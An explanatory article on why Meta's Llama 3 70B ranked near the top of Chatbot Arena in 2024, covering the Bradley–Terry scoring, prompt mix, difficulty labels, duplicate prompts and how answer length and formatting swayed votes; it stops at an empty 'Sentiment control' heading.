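# Why Llama 3 ranked so high on Chatbot Arena: the LMSYS analysis and what later evidence adds

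## How Chatbot Arena ranks models and why Llama 3's place was surprising

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people give a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site's operators use the votes to compute a score for every model and publish a ranking, which AI companies cite widely. In April 2024, Llama 3 70B, a Meta model that anyone could download, reached the top group of the English ranking, alongside the best models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then offered. Members of LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, investigated the result in *What's up with Llama 3?*, published in May 2024.

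The models in the LMSYS analysis are now outdated, but its method still matters. LMSYS examined which votes, on which prompts and for what kinds of answers, had produced a single ranking. Anyone can do the same for other leaderboards based on human votes.

### From LMSYS to Arena

LMSYS was a research collective with roots at the University of California, Berkeley. Besides the Arena, it produced Vicuna, an early open chatbot, and SGLang, software for running language models. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) announced the site in May 2023, when it had 4,700 votes on nine models from about a week of voting. Vicuna ranked first. By January 2024, the site had collected 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people, and 77% of the conversations were in English, according to the conference paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

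In September 2024, Chatbot Arena moved to its own website to give it more independence, as LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) explained. In 2025 it became a company called LMArena, with $100 million in seed funding, and in January 2026 it shortened its name to Arena.

On 22 November 2026, the main text board of Arena (2026) was based on 9.2 million votes and listed 427 models, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place. Other boards cover images, video and web development. A board for AI agents, which opened in June 2026, uses votes along with signals such as retries and signs of user disapproval, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The company makes its money from paid evaluations, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put its annualized revenue from them at $100 million. Its customers include developers whose models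 it ranks, which gives outsiders another reason to want to know how the ranking works.

### A battle, step by step

Each comparison on the site is called a battle. The user types a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. LMSYS deliberately supplied no prompts, hoping people would ask the questions they really had. A user who can't decide yet can continue the conversation with both models until one seems better. The user can vote for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote.

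A user could break the anonymity by asking a chatbot who made it, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that named a model or company. Votes that people cast after seeing the names have never counted towards the ranking, and Arena's *FAQ* confirms that they still don't.

The 2024 system chose opponents partly at random, but it gave more battles to pairs of similar strength, whose results were less certain. The operators learn little from a battle between a very strong model and a very weak one.

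### From votes to a score

At first LMSYS used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, in which a player's rating moves up or down after each game. It later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that Chiang and colleagues considered better suited to estimation. The idea is simple. Each competitor has one number for its strength, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their two numbers. On the Arena's scale, if model A has a lead of D points over model B, then

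P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A model with no lead over its opponent has a 50% chance of winning a battle. A lead of 20 points raises that to about 53%, 100 points to about 64%, and 400 points to about 91%, or odds of ten to one. Differences near the top of the table are usually small. In November 2026, for example, Gemini 4 Carbon led the runner-up by seven points, so it was expected to win 51 out of 100 battles against it.

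The operators estimate the models' strengths by finding the scores that would make the recorded votes most probable. Because the formula depends only on differences between scores, they can set one model's score to any value and measure the others relative to it. The calculation uses all the battles together, so two models that have never met can still be compared through opponents they share. It also gives less weight to each battle between a pair that meets often, so that such pairs don't dominate the result.

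Every score has a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which votes came in. In the version of the ranking that Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Several models can therefore share first place, and a model "level with" the leader may have a somewhat lower score, with too few votes to distinguish it from the leader's.

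The formula has no term for the prompt. Each model gets a single score covering every kind of request, and users choose what to ask. The prompt mix, meaning the proportions of different kinds of request, can therefore move a score without any change in the models. In an invented example, model A wins 60% of its battles against model B when the prompt asks for a story, and 40% when it asks for a proof. If 70% of the prompts ask for stories and the rest ask for proofs, A wins 54% of the battles overall and scores about 28 points higher than B. With those proportions reversed, A scores about 28 points lower.

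The real prompt mix does change. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles it inserts into ordinary single-model chats. The company said at the time that prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder, with more coding.

LMSYS (2024) also added style control to the calculation in August 2024, which estimates the scores with the length and formatting of answers held constant. This now appears to be the default for text, since Arena keeps the text ranking without style control on a separate page. When Arena chose "ordinary Bradley-Terry" for its search tool leaderboard in August 2025, it presented this as a departure, explaining that style had different effects there. Llama 3's score in April 2024 came directly from the votes, without any adjustment for style.

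### Llama 3 on the leaderboard

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training). Both were open-weight, meaning Meta published those numbers and anyone with suitable hardware could run the models. Llama 3's main rivals were closed, so people could use them only through their makers' services.

The top of the Arena had been hard to reach even for closed models. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-4 there for the first time, and Willison noted in *The king is dead* that the rest of the field had taken over a year to catch up with GPT-4. Llama 3 70B was free to download, yet by the time LMSYS published its analysis, after more than 50,000 battles, users were ranking it on a par with GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus.

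Llama 3's high Arena rank was surprising given its results on conventional tests. The best known of these was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics, marked automatically against an answer key. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus both scored higher on it than Llama 3 70B. The two rankings can differ because MMLU measures whether a model picks the right option, while the Arena measures which answer a person prefers. MMLU also contained some plainly broken questions. Ericsson (2024), in *llama/phi-3, scaling laws, and the benchmarking conundrum*, reproduced several, including one that consisted of the words "The complexity of the theory.?" and a choice between four lists of numbers. Still, if Llama 3 knew less than its rivals, people must have voted for its answers for some other reason.

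Part of Llama 3's high rank came from the prompt mix, because the model was in the leading group on the English-only board but not on the board for all languages. Readers noticed this at once. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a commenter called modeless pointed out that the high rank came from the English-only board, which visitors had to select by hand. Another reader, looking at the board for all languages by mistake, found Llama 3 70B at 1,198 points and the newest GPT-4-Turbo at 1,259. By the formula above, GPT-4-Turbo would win about 59% of battles between the two. A third complained that Llama 3 answered Portuguese questions in English.

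### Doubts and defences

One commenter in the same thread as modeless was convinced that open-source enthusiasts were voting Llama 3 up the rankings. Durner (2024), in *Chatbot Arena Trickery*, thought they easily could, because Llama 3's answers were so recognisable that a determined fan could identify the model without seeing its name. Durner called the Arena a popularity contest and suspected that it included too little professional work, such as reasoning over long documents.

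Other critics were more worried about what honest voters reward. One argued on Hacker News that a model could win over most people who asked a generic question or just wanted to chat by sounding more personal and confident. Another warned that Llama 3 could win votes with a plausible, smart-sounding answer that was entirely wrong. A third wondered whether the questions were too easy to give a better model many chances to stand out. According to modeless, Meta had made the new model less inclined to refuse requests, and users were rewarding that rather than superior knowledge or reasoning. Some readers also thought the confidence interval around Llama 3's score, which in the first days was about 15 points either way, was too wide to support any claim about its rank.

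Defenders replied that the voting was blind and that the site discarded conversations in which a model's identity was revealed. Chiang and colleagues had also found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. Five days after the release, Ericsson wrote that people seemed to be losing confidence in Chatbot Arena for the first time, but considered the alarm unfounded. Ericsson thought Llama 3 was a great model and the Arena a solid proxy for human judgement, though LMSYS should perhaps have waited a few days for the intervals to settle before publishing a score. Even the commenter who warned about smart-sounding errors granted that other benchmarks showed both Llama 3 models to be exceptionally strong for their size.

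Blind voting is a fair answer to the charge that fans voted for a name, at least where they couldn't recognise the style. It doesn't address the worry about tone, because a voter who likes a warm and confident manner can still see it when the name is hidden. Ericsson conceded that a developer could more than likely gain a few points by tuning how a model responds. Nobody in these exchanges could say how many points, or whether this had happened with Llama 3, because they each had only a handful of examples and LMSYS had the votes.

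### The four questions

Lisa Dunlap, Evan Frick, Tianle Li, Isaac Ong, Joseph Gonzalez and Wei-Lin Chiang wrote the LMSYS analysis. Several of them had helped build the Arena. The analysis focused on battles between Llama 3 70B and five other leading models: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three versions of GPT-4. Its main measure was Llama 3's win rate, the share of these battles it won, excluding ties.

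LMSYS first asked what kinds of prompts users were entering and whether Llama 3 did better on some kinds than on others. It then asked how hard the prompts were and whether the ranking would change if they were easier or harder. The third question was whether repeated prompts, or a small number of people who voted very often, distorted the win rate. The last was whether Llama 3's answers differed in character from its rivals' in a way that made users like them more.

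These four questions cover most of what the critics had raised in April, but not the complaint about confident errors. All four are about explaining the votes. To find out how often the winning answer was also correct, the authors would have had to check the answers.

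## Votes sorted by prompt: topic, difficulty, duplicates and frequent voters

Llama 3 70B met the five leading models in 8,266 battles. About a third ended in a tie, leaving 5,615 with a winner. LMSYS reported the results against each opponent with and without duplicate prompts.

| Opponent | Battles with a winner | Llama 3's win rate | Win rate without duplicate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,328 | 51.3% | 51.6% |
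| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | 349 | 50.7% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,620 | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | 881 | 48.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (April 2024) | 1,437 | 47.7% | 47.7% |

Multiplying each win rate by the number of battles gives Llama 3's wins, for example 681 against Claude 3 Opus and 686 against GPT-4-Turbo. Across all five opponents, Llama 3 won about 2,783 of 5,615 battles, or 49.6%. The margin of error for that many battles is 1.3 percentage points, so this result is indistinguishable from 50%. So is its win rate against each opponent separately. Its lowest, against GPT-4-Turbo, was 2.3 points below 50%, within the 2.6-point margin of error for their 1,437 battles.

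Llama 3 was therefore level with these models despite its lower MMLU score. A model can reach a 50% win rate by being about as good as its rivals at everything, or by winning clearly on some prompts and losing clearly on others. LMSYS sorted the battles by prompt to see which was true of Llama 3.

### Topics

LMSYS had Llama 3 70B itself assign each prompt to a topic from a list published by the AI company Reka. Llama 3's win rate was high for open-ended tasks such as brainstorming and writing, and lowest for mathematics and translation. The exception to this pattern was data processing, mostly parsing text and manipulating tables, which had the highest win rate of all. But that topic had only 19 examples, so chance could have moved the result by more than 20 points either way, and LMSYS called it inconclusive.

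Llama 3 labelled the prompts but did not judge the answers, so it had no obvious way to favour itself. Mistakes are the greater worry. A year later, the Arena's operators tested several labelling models against a panel of four larger ones (LMArena, *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*). Llama 3 70B gave the same label to 82% of the prompts the panel labelled creative writing and 90% of those it labelled mathematics. When Llama 3 applied either label, the panel agreed at least 80% of the time.

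The 2024 analysis used a different list of topics, but the test suggests that Llama 3 could usually distinguish writing prompts from mathematics prompts. Random labelling mistakes would put some mathematics prompts among the writing prompts and vice versa, which would bring the two win rates closer together. The true difference may therefore be a little larger than LMSYS found.

### Difficulty

To measure difficulty, LMSYS asked GPT-4-Turbo which of seven criteria each prompt met. A prompt's hardness score is the number it met, from 0 to 7. Li, Chiang and colleagues used the same criteria to pick test questions from Arena prompts in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). They had GPT-3.5-Turbo label 75,000 English prompts, and the last column of the table shows how many met each criterion.

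| Criterion | What the labelling model looks for | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | A request for a specific output | 57% |
| Domain knowledge | One or more specialist subjects | 63% |
| Complexity | Several components, variables or levels of reasoning | 35% |
| Problem-solving | A problem the model must actively work through | 35% |
| Creativity | A need for a creative approach | 26% |
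| Technical accuracy | A need for a technically correct answer | 39% |
| Real-world application | Some connection with practical life | 88% |

Llama 3's win rate fell from the high 50s on prompts that met few criteria to the low 40s on those that met most of them. The precision of these figures is hard to judge because LMSYS described the sample in two ways, neither of which includes the number of battles at each hardness score. In the text, LMSYS described it as 1,000 battles against the top three models on the leaderboard, but in the chart caption as English battles among six strong models, including Llama 3.

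Two tests give some evidence that the score measures something real. Li, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's labels for 200 prompts agreed with the majority view of three other leading models 85.6% of the time. They also found that in three pairs of models, such as GPT-4 and the much weaker Llama 2 70B, the stronger model's advantage grew as the hardness score rose. Language models labelled the prompts and chose the better answers, so neither test shows that people would find the same prompts hard.

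Creativity is one of the seven difficulty criteria, yet Llama 3 tended to win on creative prompts. A request for a short story, for example, gains a point for creativity and so counts as harder. This matters less at the top of the scale. Only 0.2% of the 75,000 prompts met all seven criteria, so nearly every prompt with a score of at least 6 lacks exactly one. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) gives four examples with a score of 6, including an integral and a request for graphics code, and all four lack creativity. If those examples are typical, "hard" largely means "technical", and the fall in Llama 3's win rate on hard prompts would be partly the same finding as its poor results in mathematics.

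LMSYS also fitted a decision tree, which finds the yes-or-no question that best separates the battles a model tends to win from those it tends to lose, then repeats the search within each group. The possible questions were whether a prompt met each of the seven criteria, and the tree split first on specificity. Llama 3 won about 60% of battles on prompts that weren't specific but did call for creativity, such as "Write the first chapter of a novel." Its win rate was lower on specific reasoning problems with no real-world application, such as logic puzzles.

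The 60% figure is probably a little too high, because a decision tree looks for the largest differences it can find, and some of those will be due to chance. LMSYS didn't report testing the finished tree on battles that weren't used to build it, which is the usual safeguard. The examples for the weak group don't help much either, because Llama 3 won both battles that LMSYS quoted.

### The Hard Prompts leaderboard

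On 20 May 2024, less than two weeks after the Llama 3 analysis, the Arena added a ranking that counts only votes on prompts with a hardness score of 6 or more. About 20% of over a million prompts qualified. Llama 3 70B labelled the prompts, but people's votes still decided the ranking.

Li, Chiang and Dunlap compared the new hard-prompt ranking with the ordinary English one. Claude 3 Opus moved above Llama 3 70B on hard prompts. Llama 3 8B was roughly level with an early version of GPT-4 on the English board but fell well below it on hard prompts. Some lower-ranked models gained, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Phi-3, a model trained for reasoning. This supports the earlier result with far more votes. Both sizes of Llama 3 lost ground, so the pattern seems to apply to the whole family, not just the 70B model.

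In LMArena's later test, however, Llama 3 70B identified only 49% of the prompts that the panel of larger models labeled hard, so the new board missed many hard prompts. About 77% of the prompts it labeled hard also got that label from the panel, so the board still consisted mostly of difficult prompts.

### Repeated prompts and frequent voters

The same prompt can appear in many battles, so a model that happens to answer it well can benefit many times. LMSYS searched for repeats with fuzzy string matching, which treats two prompts as the same when their wording is nearly identical, and found that about 9% were duplicates. (The post gives the fraction as 6658/7327, which is 91% and must be the share that remained.) Removing duplicates left 4,981 battles with a winner, and Llama 3 still won 49.6% of them (2,471). The biggest change in its win rate against any one opponent was 1.4 points, against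 the November 2023 version of GPT-4, where only 307 battles remained.

The operators still changed the leaderboard to limit duplicate prompts. Many newcomers started with "hello" or something similar, so from May 2024 the site counted each of the roughly 1,000 most common prompts at most 25 times when calculating the rankings. This removed 8.6% of the votes.

In *How Many User Prompts are New?*, Dunlap, Lu and colleagues later studied 355,575 battles from May to December 2024, using a test that also catches rewordings. About 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from earlier days, and 2.1% were greetings. Other repeats were favourite trick questions, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and these became more common when a new model came out. Many more came from one person putting the same prompt to several pairs of models on the same day. These repeats are less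 of a concern because each one tests different models.

People who vote very often could similarly distort the result. LMSYS listed 12,719 battles for Llama 3 70B from 7,591 voters, half of whom had voted on it only once. The most frequent voter had voted 65 times. To limit the influence of frequent voters, LMSYS calculated the win rate for each voter and averaged the results, so that every voter counted equally. This changed the win rate from 0.541 to 0.543 for Llama 3 and from 0.619 to 0.621 for Claude 3 Opus. These win rates cover all opponents and count a tie as half a win, so they aren't comparable with those in the first table.

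The dates on these figures are unreliable. LMSYS gave the period as 24 April to 1 May 2023, a year before Llama 3 existed, and evidently meant 2024. Even with the year corrected, the 68,656 battles listed for Claude 3 Opus seem far too many for one week. They make up 9% of all the votes the site had ever collected.

Still, simple arithmetic supports the conclusion. If the busiest voter had chosen Llama 3 all 65 times, when a neutral person would have chosen it half the time, its win rate would have risen by about a quarter of a percentage point. But the averaging can't rule out a large number of fans who each voted once or twice, because their votes look just like those of ordinary users.

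### How far the prompt mix can move a model

LMSYS showed its topic results only as a chart, but it also released the battles. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), a paper mainly about differences in style, analyzed 1,678 of them, in which Llama 3 70B faced GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort the prompts into STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics, including coding), writing, or neither. The writing class included stories, humanities questions and casual chat.

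Llama 3 won 57% of the 555 writing battles and 44% of the 693 STEM battles. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the 13-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama 3 won 50% of all 1,678 battles against these rivals because its lead in writing offset its deficit in STEM.

A different prompt mix would have produced a different average. Suppose every prompt is either writing or STEM, and Llama 3's win rate in each class stays the same:

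- With 70% writing, it wins 0.7 × 57% + 0.3 × 44% = 53.1% of battles.
- With 30% writing, it wins 0.3 × 57% + 0.7 × 44% = 47.9%.

On the Arena's scale, the first result puts Llama 3 about 22 points above its opponents and the second about 15 points below them. This swing of about 36 points is larger than the gap of about 25 points between Llama 3's best and worst results in the first table. A full recalculation of the leaderboard would give somewhat different numbers, since every other model's score would change too. But the choice of prompts could clearly decide the order of closely matched models.

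Llama 3 probably lost many technical battles because its answers were worse, and not only because of voters' tastes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported results on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with answers that a computer can check. Llama 3 70B scored 26% in mathematics, against 40% for the April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo, and 29% in coding, against 46%. The two were level at following instructions, with 68.5% and 68.4%.

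The Arena's prompt mix has since moved away from Llama 3's strengths, with more hard prompts and coding and less creative writing. In July 2025, LMArena released 140,000 conversations from the preceding three months. In the most recent part of that data, 37% of prompts were hard, 26% involved coding, 12% were creative writing and 7% were mathematics. (A prompt can belong to several categories.)

Part of the increase in hard prompts came from a change in the labelling model, from Llama 3 70B to the newer DeepSeek V3. In LMArena's test, DeepSeek V3 labelled about a fifth more prompts as hard than Llama 3 did. That would raise the share of hard prompts from 20% to about 24%, so most of the rise to 37% must have another cause. LMArena pointed out that the change of model also accounted for most of an apparent fall in prompts that test instruction-following.

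A prompt's place in the conversation also affected scores. Since May 2025, users had been able to continue a conversation with two new models after voting and seeing which models had answered. The new models received the winning answer as context. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell less when the earlier answer had come from another Gemini model, so a model's score depended partly on which model had written the earlier answer.

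### A ranking for each prompt or each person

If the best model depends on the prompt, each kind of prompt needs its own ranking. The Arena has separate rankings for broad categories, but narrow ones get too few votes. Requests for help with SQL, a database language, made up only 0.6% of prompts. Frick and colleagues estimated that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, and that the site would have to collect around a million votes in total to get that many.

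Frick and colleagues instead trained a language model to predict a whole leaderboard for each prompt. They kept the Bradley–Terry formula but let each model's strength vary with the prompt. The ordinary leaderboard is the special case in which the strengths are the same for every prompt. They trained the system on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models. It can rank models for a rare kind of prompt because it also learns from votes on similar prompts.

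They then tested the new system on 41,507 battles it hadn't seen. The ordinary leaderboard predicted the winners better than a coin toss, and the new system's improvement over the leaderboard was several times larger than the leaderboard's improvement over the coin toss. So most of what could be predicted about these votes depended on the prompt, which the single ranking doesn't take into account.

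In January 2025, Frick and colleagues also entered the system in the Arena as a competitor. It sent each prompt to whichever of 34 models it predicted would do best, often OpenAI's o1 for mathematics and an experimental Gemini model for creative writing. The best version scored 1,389, 25 points above that Gemini model, the strongest of the 34. The whole gain came from matching models to prompts, since the models themselves had not improved.

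Another approach is to let readers choose the mix of prompts themselves. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that rankings in LMArena's data differed substantially between categories, and presented an interface in which users select and weight the kinds of prompt that matter to them and see how the ranking changes. It also noted that people often vote on problems where their preference is a poor guide to which answer is correct, and that no choice of weights can correct this.

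*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 people who had voted in at least 25 battles in an early Arena dataset. It compared each person's ranking with the overall one using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings but only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model. The paper concluded that a single leaderboard is actively misleading for most users.

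There is too little data per person to support that. These people had entered 59 different prompts on average, and the dataset covers 20 models, so a typical person may have seen each model only about six times. Rankings built from so few results would differ a lot by chance even if everyone had exactly the same tastes. Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the average correlation differed from zero, but it would be more useful to compare it with the correlation expected from people who share the same preferences and vote this rarely. The two methods also gave very different answers from the same votes, which differences in people's tastes can't explain.

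They did find that a person's topics and writing style helped to predict that person's ranking. Predictions using this information had 35% less error for Elo and 12% less for Bradley–Terry than assuming the average ranking for everyone. But they measured this on only 18 people, the same 18 they had used to choose the design of their prediction models, which tends to make results look better than they are.

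## Tone, length and formatting: what the votes show about style

Critics in April 2024 suspected that voters liked Llama 3's distinctive manner more than its knowledge. When one user asked for an explanation of entropy using only words that start with A or T, Llama 3 began "What an intriguing inquiry!", breaking the rule with its first word. It still beat GPT-4-Turbo, which also broke the rule but was less cheerful. Llama 3 began another answer with a similar exclamation and lost to Claude 3 Opus. LMSYS published both examples, then tried to measure Llama 3's manner across all the battles.

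### The tone test

LMSYS measured four traits. An answer counted as excited if it contained an exclamation mark. For positivity, friendliness and conversational manner, LMSYS used GPT-3.5 as an LLM judge, rating each answer from 1 to 5 in place of a person. It then recorded which answer in each battle scored higher. Llama 3's answers generally scored higher than its opponents' on all four traits.

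All four were also more common in the battles Llama 3 won than in those it lost. But LMSYS called the difference relatively small, especially for positivity and friendliness, and concluded only that tone might play a role.

The measurements were crude. Many programming languages use an exclamation mark to mean "not", so a response could be scored as excited because it contained a few lines of code. LMSYS also didn't report checking GPT-3.5's ratings against human ratings.

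A bigger problem is that the type of prompt may be a confounder, affecting both a trait such as friendliness and the vote. Llama 3 won more often on writing prompts, which also give a model more room to be friendly. Suppose friendliness had no effect on votes, and Llama 3 was the friendlier model in 80% of writing battles and 50% of STEM battles, whether it won or lost. With the win rates and numbers of battles in the VibeCheck data, it would still have been friendlier in 65% of its wins and 61% of its losses. A small difference of the kind LMSYS found could therefore come entirely from the mix of prompts.

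### VibeCheck

LMSYS chose its four traits in advance. VibeCheck, the system that Dunlap and colleagues built a few months later, uses language models to look for the traits as well as to measure them. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a sample of 20 prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and proposes traits on which the answers differ. Each trait has a low end and a high end, such as "formal" and "friendly".
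2. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, decide which answer in each battle is higher on each trait. They see every pair twice, in both orders, and a judge whose verdict changes with the order counts as undecided.
3. The system drops traits on which the judges agree little more than chance would predict, and traits that barely separate the two sides.
4. GPT-4o examines the battles where the remaining traits pointed to the wrong model as the writer, and proposes new traits that might do better.

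The researchers ran three rounds and kept ten traits. They then fitted two logistic regressions, which estimate how several factors together shift the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. One predicted which model had written an answer, and the other predicted which answer the voter had chosen. They used 839 of the battles between Llama 3 and GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus to fit both regressions, and the other 839 to test them.

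The traits were enough to identify the writer 80% of the time. This gives some support to Durner's suspicion that a fan could recognise Llama 3 without seeing its name, although a fan would have to pick it out from dozens of models.

Predicting the vote was much harder. Dunlap and colleagues give an accuracy of 61% in their abstract, but in the detailed results the ten discovered traits reached 59.3%. A preset list of ten common traits, written by GPT-4o without seeing any answers, reached 61.1%. With 839 test battles, the margin of error is about three points, so the two lists did about equally well, and both were only modestly better than chance. Most of what made Llama 3 recognisable evidently had little to do with why people voted for it.

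The table below shows this trait by trait. Llama 3's lead runs from −1 (always lower than its rival on the trait) to 1 (always higher). A positive vote coefficient means that answers higher on the trait tended to win when the other nine traits were equal. The p-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least that far from zero if the trait had no connection with the vote.

| Trait | Llama 3's lead | Vote coefficient | p-value |
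|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic, friendly tone | 0.37 | −0.07 | 0.54 |
| Bold or italics for key points | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Questions and suggestions to the user | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Fuller formatting | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.0006 |
| Humour | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Personal pronouns | 0.17 | −0.23 | 0.06 |
| Avoiding sensitive topics | −0.07 | −0.30 | 0.14 |
| Comments on ethics | −0.08 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
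| Admitting limits | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Formal language | −0.15 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

Dunlap and colleagues concluded that Arena users liked humour, formatting and less comment on ethics, all of which Llama 3 offered. When asked whether Iran's supreme leader was a real-life Dr. Evil, Llama 3 played along with a joking list of differences, while GPT-4 called the comparison inappropriate. But formatting is the only one of the three traits whose coefficient is clearly not due to chance. Its coefficient of 0.46 means that, in an otherwise even match, the more fully formatted answer would have a 61% chance of winning.

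The evidence on friendly tone is contradictory. In the caption to their main chart, which covers a slightly different set of ten traits, Dunlap and colleagues list it among the traits associated with winning. In the results above, its coefficient is slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero, even though it was the trait that most set Llama 3 apart. LMSYS's finding that friendlier answers won slightly more often can still be true, because friendly answers also tend to be funnier and livelier to look at. Once the regression accounts for those traits, friendliness may have no further association with winning.

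The effect of tone also depended on the kind of prompt. On STEM prompts, humour (from the preset list of traits) counted against an answer (−0.61, p = 0.03), as did an enthusiastic tone (from the discovered traits; −0.54, p = 0.02). Voters favoured specialist vocabulary and logical rigour on these prompts. On writing prompts, humour and emotion had positive coefficients, but these were small enough to be chance, and clear structure and imaginative ideas were better predictors. The STEM result on enthusiasm should be read with caution, because the same regression included a nearly identical trait, "engagement and enthusiasm", which had a positive coefficient of 0.30. A regression can't reliably separate the effects of two traits that overlap that much.

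Style also predicted votes less accurately on STEM prompts (57%) than on writing prompts (62%). The STEM figure is close to the 56% accuracy of always guessing that Llama 3 would lose.

The preset list gives some support to the critics' complaint about confident errors, because assertive answers won more often (0.24, p = 0.04). But the test covered ten traits, so one such result could easily be luck. VibeCheck is poorly suited to settling the question, because its judges make the same mistakes that voters might. GPT-4o-mini, for example, rated Llama 3's answer about a parabola more technically accurate than GPT-4's, although Llama 3 had the direction wrong and GPT-4 had it right. In a test on an older comparison of ChatGPT with human writers, VibeCheck found most of the differences that 200 human annotators had noticed, but missed that ChatGPT made up facts.

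### Style control

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* estimated how much length and formatting affected Arena votes. It added four features of each answer to the score calculation: length in tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

With a and b as the two models' strengths, style control extends the Bradley–Terry formula with a term for each difference in style:

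P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Here z₁ to z₄ are the differences between the two answers in length, lists, headers and bold, and each γ is the weight voters gave to that difference. The operators estimate the strengths and weights together from the recorded votes. If a model wins partly because its answers are long, the length term accounts for some of that success, and the model's estimated strength falls.

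Each difference is relative. For length it is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so that answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalised these values to make the four weights comparable. If it did this in the usual way, one unit is one standard deviation, which is a fairly ordinary difference between two answers.

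The weights were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If two equally strong models give answers that differ only in length, by one unit, the longer answer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or about 56%. That equals a 43-point advantage on the Arena's scale, more than the 25 or so points that separated Llama 3's best and worst results against its five main rivals. One more unit of lists adds only about five points.

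Formatting looks less important in the LMSYS analysis than in VibeCheck, partly because heavily formatted answers are usually long and LMSYS counted length separately. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, and the weights for headers and bold also rose. VibeCheck's ten traits didn't include length, so its formatting coefficient probably reflects some of the appeal of longer answers. *chatbot arena analysis*, by the blogger ascl1u, also found that word count was by far the best predictor among the style features of Arena answers, and it found no significant effect of flattery.

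The adjustment reordered the leaderboard considerably. The table lists Llama 3's five main rivals from the May analysis, followed by two small models that had ranked surprisingly high.

| Model | Rank from votes alone | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (April 2024) | 11 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
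| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | 17 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Four of the five rivals rose. Claude 3 Opus gained two places from the length adjustment and eight from the formatting adjustment, which suggests that it had been losing votes mainly because of its plain layout. On hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th, so presentation seems to have influenced technical users too.

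### Llama 3 with style held constant

LMSYS's comparison covered only 20 models, which by then did not include Llama 3 70B. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025) contains a copy of the Arena's table from 12 June 2025, where Llama 3 70B was 93rd on votes alone and 88th with style control. With style control, Claude 3 Opus rose from 73rd to 49th, and the April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo from 66th to 47th. The smaller Llama 3 8B barely moved, from 119th to 120th.

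Length and formatting therefore hadn't inflated Llama 3's rank against the field as a whole. If anything, they had lowered it slightly, perhaps because many of the newer models around it wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers. But style control raised Llama 3's old rivals much more than it raised Llama 3, and the gap between Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus grew from 20 places to 39.

Differences in rank are a poor measure of differences in score, because many models in the middle of the table have similar scores. On the unadjusted board, a rise of 24 places from Claude 3 Opus's position corresponded to about 25 points, and a rise of five places from Llama 3's to about five. By this rough estimate, length and formatting had given Llama 3 an advantage of about 20 points over Claude 3 Opus. These ranks also cover all languages and another year of votes, so they can't show exactly how much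 style contributed to the English ranking of April 2024. Arena has since released the full history of its leaderboards with and without style control, which allows the same comparison for other dates.

### Sentiment control

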